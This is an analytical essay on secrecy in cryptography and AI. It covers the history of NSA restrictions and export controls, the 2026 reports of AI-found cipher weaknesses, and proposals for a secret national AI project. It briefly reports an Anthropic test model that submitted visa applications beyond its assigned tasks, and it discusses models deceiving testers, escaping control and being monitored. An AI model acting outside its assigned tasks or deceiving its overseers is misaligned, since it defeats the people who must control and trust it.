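The British lead was two to seven years. GCHQ did little with it because computers of the time were slow and few people were allowed to know about the idea and look for uses. Diffie and Hellman also proposed something the British had missed, digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. For the last twenty years of secrecy, GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had been first.

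### A method that stayed secret for sixteen years

Secrecy worked much better for differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking codes. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the coded versions differ. If some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, they reveal parts of the key.

IBM researchers knew of this attack by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM agreed not to explain the design, because doing so would have revealed the attack and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, published the attack in 1990, and one of IBM's designers confirmed the story in 1994.

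Outsiders could see all along that IBM had chosen parts of the cipher by some unexplained rule, but many suspected that the rule hid a weakness rather than a strength. Keeping the attack secret helped American eavesdroppers and hurt anyone who designed a cipher without knowing about it. In 1987, researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher that the attack breaks easily.

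It is hard to say which of these cases is typical, because historians know about secrets that someone later found or released but cannot count the ones that agencies still hold. A list of famous rediscoveries therefore makes secrecy look weaker than it is. On the other hand, very few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, and thousands do now.

### The NSA and the professors

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the professional society for electrical engineers to warn that publishing papers on cryptography might violate the rules on arms exports. He wrote as a private citizen and did not mention his employer, and the NSA said it had not asked him to write. The letter still alarmed universities. Hellman presented two papers at a conference that October in place of his students, because Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect the students. At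 MIT, Rivest and his colleagues had promised copies of their paper to readers of *Scientific American*. Thousands of readers had written in, but the researchers held the copies back for some months while lawyers considered the risk. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing their ideas about cryptography.

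The government also used patent secrecy orders. In April 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and another on a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, officials lifted Davida's order within about two months and the Seattle group's within about six. Neither case led to a ruling on the law. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, although defence agencies had requested more than 41,000 in forty years.

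Admiral Bobby Ray Inman then became the first NSA director to argue his case in public. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography would seriously damage the government's ability to read foreign messages and protect its own. He had also suggested that the NSA might need authority over cryptography like the Department of Energy's authority over atomic research. Such authority could have made new ciphers born secret.

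Congress did not give Inman that authority, so he negotiated. In February 1981, a group of academics, university officials and the NSA's general counsel recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold material, and a small committee could advise on disputes, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists in other fields that they would face a "tidal wave" of public anger and restrictive laws if they did not accept a similar arrangement.

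Many cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA for review, and the agency asked for few changes. The review seems to have delayed publication by weeks at most, and it gave the agency an early look at new work. It could not cover foreigners or people who chose not to take part. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle on fast ciphers, but someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer in California, who posted it on the internet.

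Secrecy orders worked no better on research that had already spread. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office put one on a method by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues for proving one's identity without revealing a password. The inventors were foreigners working abroad and had already presented the method at conferences. Officials withdrew the order soon afterwards.

### The export controls of the 1990s

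By the 1990s the government could no longer keep the mathematics secret, so it tried to limit exports of products that used it. Export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. From 1992, companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no more than 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Trying every key for the 128-bit version would take 2⁸⁸ times as many attempts. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and some larger machines.

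The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for the government to listen. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that officials proposed the chip in 1993 and planned to have government agencies hold copies of the keys. The chip's cipher was secret. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users encrypt their messages while blocking the government's access, and the administration eventually dropped the plan.

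Export officials had particular trouble separating software from speech. In 1994 they told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program that had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, used this difference to export a later version. They printed its source code as books, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. Courts were also considering Bernstein's challenge to the licensing rules. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions on ordinary commercial encryption.

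These controls had little effect on what foreign mathematicians knew, but they delayed strong encryption in popular products by most of a decade. The NSA may have wanted this delay, since it could read weakly encrypted traffic in the meantime. The controls caused the delay because a few large American companies made most of the world's software and obeyed the rules.

The weak ciphers remained in use after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted keys of the old export length, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. Breaking such a key at the time took several hours and cost about $100 in rented computing.

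### The weaknesses of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer systems designed to resist quantum computers.

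Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. Both companies had told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they were restricting their models from helping people develop new attacks and would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027.

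An attack can weaken a cipher without breaking it. If the best known attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps, a new one that needs 2¹⁰⁰ is about 268 million times as fast, but still far beyond what any computer can do. The companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge how large their improvement is.

They did give rivals a hint, however. Moving to post-quantum cryptography avoids the weaknesses, so a foreign code-breaker can guess that the weaknesses are in the older public-key systems it replaces. The government could hardly have avoided this, since people will not replace those systems at great expense unless they are told something is wrong.

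### What unnamed sources added

Much of the rest comes from anonymous sources. Constantin (2026) lists the reports in order in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics that might break encryption. A few days later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped this work because the NSA wanted them to. Axios and Reuters followed on 6 December.

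According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google had almost entirely halted its work in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is "unclear if all did". According to VandeHei, the companies had been talking privately with officials since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

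Reuters's sources described three further proposals. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

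On 8 December, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described the limits as a directive that would also cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research. It said the NSA's legal authority was unclear. "Directive" may be too strong, given what Reuters could not confirm. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause, and the NSA, Google and Anthropic did not answer Reuters's questions.

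The pause may also be narrower than it sounds. On 30 November, when Anthropic's work was supposedly on hold, it published AI-assisted results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum systems. Either the company had finished that research before the pause, or the NSA had not asked it to stop.

Anthropic handled the lattice results much more openly than the weaknesses it withheld. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the company privately showed them to several cryptographers in November. A new group of well-known cryptographers then reviewed them and found no practical break of the standards in use. The proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks. The group announced its existence shortly before publishing anything, which set off rumours of a catastrophe. Flerov had drawn a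 better conclusion from the silence of American physicists, but in both cases outsiders noticed the secrecy before they knew what it concealed.

### Who should decide?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and a special case, Geo News reports. He said the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when", though his company also needs the government's goodwill.

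The practical argument for delaying code-breaking research is that replacing encryption takes years, and each month that an enemy lacks a new attack lets more users switch. Attackers can also record messages today and decrypt them later, and a better cipher can't protect messages they have already recorded. A pause also protects against theft in a way that keeping a finished attack secret does not, because there is nothing yet for a spy to steal.

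Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right about the long run, but IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years, and a far shorter delay would be useful now.

The harm from a pause depends on how close the competition is. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is two-thirds of a 90-day lead, but only a quarter of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimates. A pause does no harm if no Chinese laboratory is looking for the same attacks, and American officials may know more than the public about whether any are.

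Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, accepts keeping dangerous findings secret but not slowing the research that produces them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests the two companies may be less content with a pause than Altman sounded.

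Castro argues that restrictions would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, because defenders need researchers to find weaknesses. This argument is less persuasive for known weaknesses in old ciphers than for ordinary software flaws, because an operator can replace a cipher without knowing what is wrong with it, while a programmer has to see a flaw to repair it. The argument is much stronger for the new post-quantum ciphers. If a pause kept the best AI models from attacking them, the government would be hurrying everyone onto standards that those models had not fully tested.

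Another worry about the proposed first look is that the NSA could use a weakness to read foreign messages before telling anyone to repair it. Castro recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the agency's secret efforts to undermine encryption, including its influence over an official algorithm for generating keys. The government's standards institute later withdrew the algorithm. Companies and foreign governments that remember this may doubt the NSA's advice even when it is good.

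Clearances would also exclude many of the people who do the work. AI companies employ cryptographers from all over the world, and one of Reuters's sources said some non-Americans might be barred from seeing their own research. The 1987 secrecy order on Shamir's group had the same absurd effect.

The NSA would have fewer people to persuade now than in Inman's time. A professor in 1979 needed only a pencil and perhaps a modest computer, so the agency would have had to persuade every mathematician in the field. The new attacks apparently came from unreleased models that only a few companies own, and officials could reach those companies with a few calls. This advantage will shrink as other developers, including Chinese ones that publish their models' weights, build equally capable models.

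### Two companies, separate discoveries

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third could too. Neither seems to have needed the other's results, and both said they succeeded in "recent months". According to VandeHei, Google had also made unexpectedly fast progress, though less than the other two. The ability to find such weaknesses therefore seems to depend on having a frontier model and applying it to the problem, rather than on one brilliant person or a secret trick.

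This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, or how far apart in time they found them. Their researchers read the same papers, build similar models and sometimes change employers, so one group may have had some hint of the other's work even if they worked "separately". The evidence is also little help in estimating how soon a laboratory with a weaker model would succeed.

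Knowing how many weaknesses both companies found would help estimate how many such models could find in total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If one company found *a* weaknesses, the other found *b*, and *c* were the same, such models could find roughly *ab*/*c*. Suppose each company found six. If four were the same, the models could find about nine, and the two companies together found eight of them. If only one was the same, the models could find about 36, and the companies found eleven.

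If the overlap is large, a Chinese laboratory with a similar model would probably find the same weaknesses, so hiding them would do little more than delay the laboratory until it built that model. If the overlap is small, each secret might last longer, but the laboratory could find other weaknesses that the Americans did not know about. The formula assumes that all weaknesses are equally hard to find, but both companies would tend to find the easy ones first, so the formula would underestimate how many remain.

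## What would a secret state AI project gain and lose?

The reported pause on code-breaking covers one kind of research at three companies. Since 2024, several writers and officials have proposed that the US government lead the development of frontier AI as a whole, often citing the Manhattan Project. Some want to copy its secrecy, while others mainly want its funding and urgency.

### The proposals

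Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, by about 2027. In one of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that thousands of people at American companies had access to the most important secrets with almost no vetting. He thought denying China those secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He argued that probably only dozens of people at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough, so companies could vet and watch them closely. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their strategies secret although an employee could give them away in an hour.

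Aschenbrenner doubted that a company could stop a determined state without government help. He predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the government would take charge in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and did not expect formal nationalisation.

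In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission seems to have cared more about speed than secrecy. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to contract with AI companies, and that the commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch. He also mentioned the Apollo programme, which the government ran largely in public.

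In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies run the largest training runs together, in heavily guarded facilities. They would begin with a pilot project and gradually bring in competing efforts. An international agency would check that countries followed common safety rules and that nobody trained a frontier model in secret. Outsiders would therefore know that the project existed, but not how its models worked. Belfield expects the plan to take years or decades to carry out.

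The government's own steps in late 2026 have been much smaller. In September, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The intelligence director now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

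The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins and ways around their models' safeguards. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force is relying on existing law to make companies behave responsibly (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*).

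None of this amounts to a state project, but the reporting system would create a new secret. A complete file of recent break-ins and working attacks on safeguards would help anyone who wanted to steal or misuse the leading models, so the government would have to guard it at least as well as the companies guard their own records.

Some in Congress want more openness as well as more protection. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models, and recommended building one. A secret project would help protect against extraction but make such an alternative harder to build, because it would compete with open developers for researchers and chips.

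### How much longer would the lead be?

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research. A company whose precautions slowed it by 10 percent would lose ground to its competitors, but he thinks the country would gain if every company accepted the same delay. He argues that America would do better to progress at 90 percent of full speed and keep the results as a lead over China than to progress at full speed and have rivals steal everything immediately.

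The real choice is less extreme. Suppose secrecy slows the project by a fraction *s* and stops leaks that would have saved its rivals *g* months of work each year. The lead then changes by *g* − 12*s* months a year. With a 10 percent slowdown, secrecy increases the lead if the leaks it stops would have saved rivals more than 1.2 months a year. With a 30 percent slowdown, the threshold is 3.6 months. If the leaks would have saved rivals only one month a year, a project slowed by 30 percent would lose 2.6 months of its lead annually, and a seven-month lead would disappear in less than three years.

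Nobody has published good measurements of *s* or *g*. But Chinese companies have stayed roughly four to eight months behind while American security was mediocre, so they evidently could not steal and use everything immediately. They have also made discoveries of their own. Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning among the advances that American companies most needed to protect, but DeepSeek released R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, seven months after his essay. Aschenbrenner also says the physicists kept their graphite results secret just in time, but the impurity of Germany's graphite probably mattered more.

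But a state project could hide more than a company can. If it had no customers, rivals could not distil its models or learn from its product launches what was worth trying. It would also have no customer revenue. Belfield expected in 2024 that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions for chips and power.

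He wants the longer lead mainly as time for safety work. A project with a lead of one or two years could pause to investigate a worrying test result, while one with a lead of one or two months would have to race. The argument is serious, but it depends on leaders who know how large the lead is and are willing to give up some of it. If China locked down its laboratories too, American officials would have much less evidence that they had time to pause.

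The Manhattan Project had this problem. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project, which used 0.4 percent of US economic output in 1944. Without the American effort, the Soviet Union would also have had no bomb secrets to steal. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield concludes that experts should find out whether a race exists and be careful when people emphasise secrecy. That advice is easier to follow with hindsight, since Germany had begun official fission research in 1939 and American officials could not safely assume that it had stalled.

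The other expected benefit is less misuse, since fewer people could use the most dangerous models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four possible futures by their risks. In a "light-touch" future, private companies continue with little government intervention. "Threat of sabotage" means countries hold one another back by threatening to damage rival projects. "Lock-in" means a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

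| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt AI worldwide, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high in the light-touch future and low under a national project, but they rate the risks of war and lock-in as medium in the first and high in the second. They don't expect a national project to make loss of control less likely. These ratings are their own judgement, and both favour a halt. The low rating for misuse may be optimistic as long as Chinese developers release comparable open-weight models some months later.

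### Who could get a clearance?

Classifying frontier AI research would exclude many of the people who do it, because an executive order of 1995 normally restricts classified information to US citizens. Agencies can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a particular programme, but only if they have a compelling reason.

No public count exists of foreign staff at the leading companies. The closest evidence comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. All 11 new researchers Meta named for its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to The New York Times.

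These figures don't show how many researchers would fail to get a clearance. Many immigrants become citizens and can then apply for one, while some foreigners took their first degree in the United States. Investigators may also turn down a citizen who has close family in China. In late 2024 a typical top-secret clearance took about eight months, which is also CAISI's estimate of the American lead over China.

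Aschenbrenner would answer that the core team needs only a few hundred people, and the United States could surely find that many cleared experts. But it would have to select them by citizenship as well as ability, leaving out thousands of experienced researchers. Some of them would continue their work at universities or foreign companies, where American secrecy rules would have little force. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) contends that the wartime project owed its success to talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned this better than the United States.

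The Manhattan Project relied on recent immigrants such as Fermi, who did not become an American citizen until July 1944. Of the spies Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Koval, only Fuchs was born outside the United States, so excluding foreigners would have stopped only him. The comparison with China is imperfect, because the Soviet Union recruited largely through communist sympathies, while China can also put pressure on researchers' relatives or offer researchers companies at home. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 warned that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad measures against China.

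A state can also transfer knowledge abroad by driving a scientist out. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military during the war. In 1950 the US government accused him of communist ties and revoked his clearance. It held him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. He still had his skill, though some of his knowledge was probably out of date by then.

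### Who would check the work?

Independent evaluators and university researchers can now test many frontier models, even if companies limit what these outsiders see and publish. A secret project could replace the outsiders with security-cleared inspectors. The nuclear weapons programme offers a precedent, because scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warhead designs. The two laboratories compete, which gives each a reason to find the other's mistakes.

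Internal review works less well when officials want to avoid embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic programme injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without informed consent, to learn how the body handles it. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told colleagues to classify any document about human experiments that might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Most Americans did not hear about the injections until the 1990s. An AI project would have similar reasons to hide that a model had deceived its testers or escaped their control.

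Secrecy would also slow the project's own safety research. *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that security strong enough to stop a state attacker would greatly slow both safety work and work on making models more capable. Safety researchers often need direct access to a model's weights, and they learn a lot from trying one another's methods on different models. In a secret project, they would have to wait for permission to do either.

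Secrecy could also keep rivals from learning about safety methods they could have used. The government could release such methods selectively, as it did in December 1962, when the Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would endanger Americans too.

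AI safety methods are harder to separate from the rest of AI research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. An official who released such a method today would help rivals build better products and perhaps better weapons. Even a warning that a model had tricked its testers in a new way would reveal something about the model's abilities. A cautious official might therefore withhold the most important findings.

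### Who would control it?

Aschenbrenner also wants a state project because he doesn't want a company's chief executive to command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He has more trust in the government's long-established restraints, including courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) also calls for taking control of AI away from a few owners. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, and observes that every major technological revolution has produced calls for political control.

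In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. A nuclear weapon does harm when a leader launches it, but a released AI model can do harm later, when any of its users uses it maliciously. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to such a release. This difference partly supports a secret project, because those users would have no access to a model that only the government used. But the project would also give up much of the model's value, because an AI model, unlike a bomb, is useful to many people outside the government.

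Gibbons does find the analogy useful as a warning about putting too much responsibility in one person's hands. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the first use of nuclear weapons. She compares the president to AI company heads who decide when to release a model. The comparison also counts against Aschenbrenner's remedy, which could take power from several executives and give it to one president. Clayton's task force already reports to the president and his chief of staff.

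Secrecy would also weaken the restraints that Aschenbrenner trusts. Groves kept even Vice President Truman uninformed. Oversight would probably be better now, because Congress has had permanent intelligence committees with access to secret programmes since the 1970s. But their members can't openly discuss what they learn, so voters would have to trust them.

### Rivals and allies

The project's existence would be harder to hide than its methods. Several hundred well-known researchers would stop publishing and move to the same place, and Flerov inferred that the American bomb project existed from much less evidence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* predicts that another superpower would track the movements of notable American researchers. The data centres would be even more conspicuous. Belfield expected the largest training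 run of 2030 to need a data centre drawing about 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

Rivals would therefore know about the project but not how close it was to success. If they believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, they might sabotage or attack its data centres before it succeeded. Barnett and Scher point out that mutual threats of sabotage can work only while countries can see one another's progress. Security would have to keep out terrorists but still let other states observe the project, which the strictest security would prevent. The government could tell rivals some facts about its progress or let them inspect a facility, but it would have to decide that reassuring them was worth giving up some secrecy.

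Aschenbrenner would reply that a large lead lets the United States dictate terms and stop dangerous countries from building their own superintelligence. That could be true once the lead was secure, but the greatest danger would come earlier, while rivals could still attack.

Allies that were shut out might also build their own AI, as Britain built its own bomb after Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. An AI project would depend on foreign suppliers too, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing supply chains could let China hide sabotage in American data centres, and that moving production home would take years. Belfield's partnership would give allies a share in the project and a reason not to compete with it. But it would also give more people access to the secrets, and the Manhattan Project admitted the Soviet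 spy Klaus Fuchs because it trusted Britain's security checks.

### When AI does the research

Most of these drawbacks arise because people have to know the secrets, so they would change if AI did more of the research. METR's October study suggested that AI may already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But models still seem much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Scher wrote in June that people were still important to AI research, but that this would probably change substantially within several years.

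Automation would make some secrets easier to keep because fewer people would have to know them. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a secret in a year, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 people, about 10 percent for 100 and 2 percent for 20. A team of 20 would also be small enough to staff with cleared citizens, so the loss of foreign researchers would matter less.

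AI systems doing research would also work under rules that people would hate. They could work entirely inside a guarded data centre, and the project could record everything they wrote. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. An AI model could test two secret techniques together and report only the result, so that no person had to know both. This would avoid some of the errors and delays that compartments cause, provided that the project could trust the model. AI systems don't always stay within their assigned tasks, as the Anthropic model that applied for visas showed.

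The main danger is that a thief could copy an automated researcher. If a model could do frontier research by itself, its weights file would contain much of the skill that RAND describes as spread across code, documents and people, so a thief could also use it to build the next model. Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most keeps him awake is China stealing an automated researcher and immediately starting to improve it, even if China had been far behind. China would still need enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas, but it has large data centres. Automation would move secrets out of people's heads and into a file that is easier to guard, but a single theft could then expose most of them.

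A rival could also reach the leader's current capabilities without stealing anything, because its own models would improve too. Suppose the leader's models double the pace of its research when a rival is seven months behind. The rival gets the same speedup seven months later, by which time the leader has made progress that would have taken 14 months at the old pace. Both then work at double speed, so the rival stays seven months behind, but the gap in capability is twice as large as before.

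But each secret would expire sooner. An idea that would once have taken the rival's researchers six months to rediscover might take them three. Secrecy would help most at the beginning, when only the leader had a model that could speed up research. If the leader sold access to that model, rivals could use it in their own work instead of waiting seven months for the same advantage. Keeping it inside a state project would deny them that help.

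Automation would make the project harder to hold to account. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of detecting a covert AI project, and an automated project with 20 people would have few potential whistleblowers. Aschenbrenner trusts the government partly because generals would refuse illegal orders, but if AI did most of the work, the president would need far fewer people to agree.
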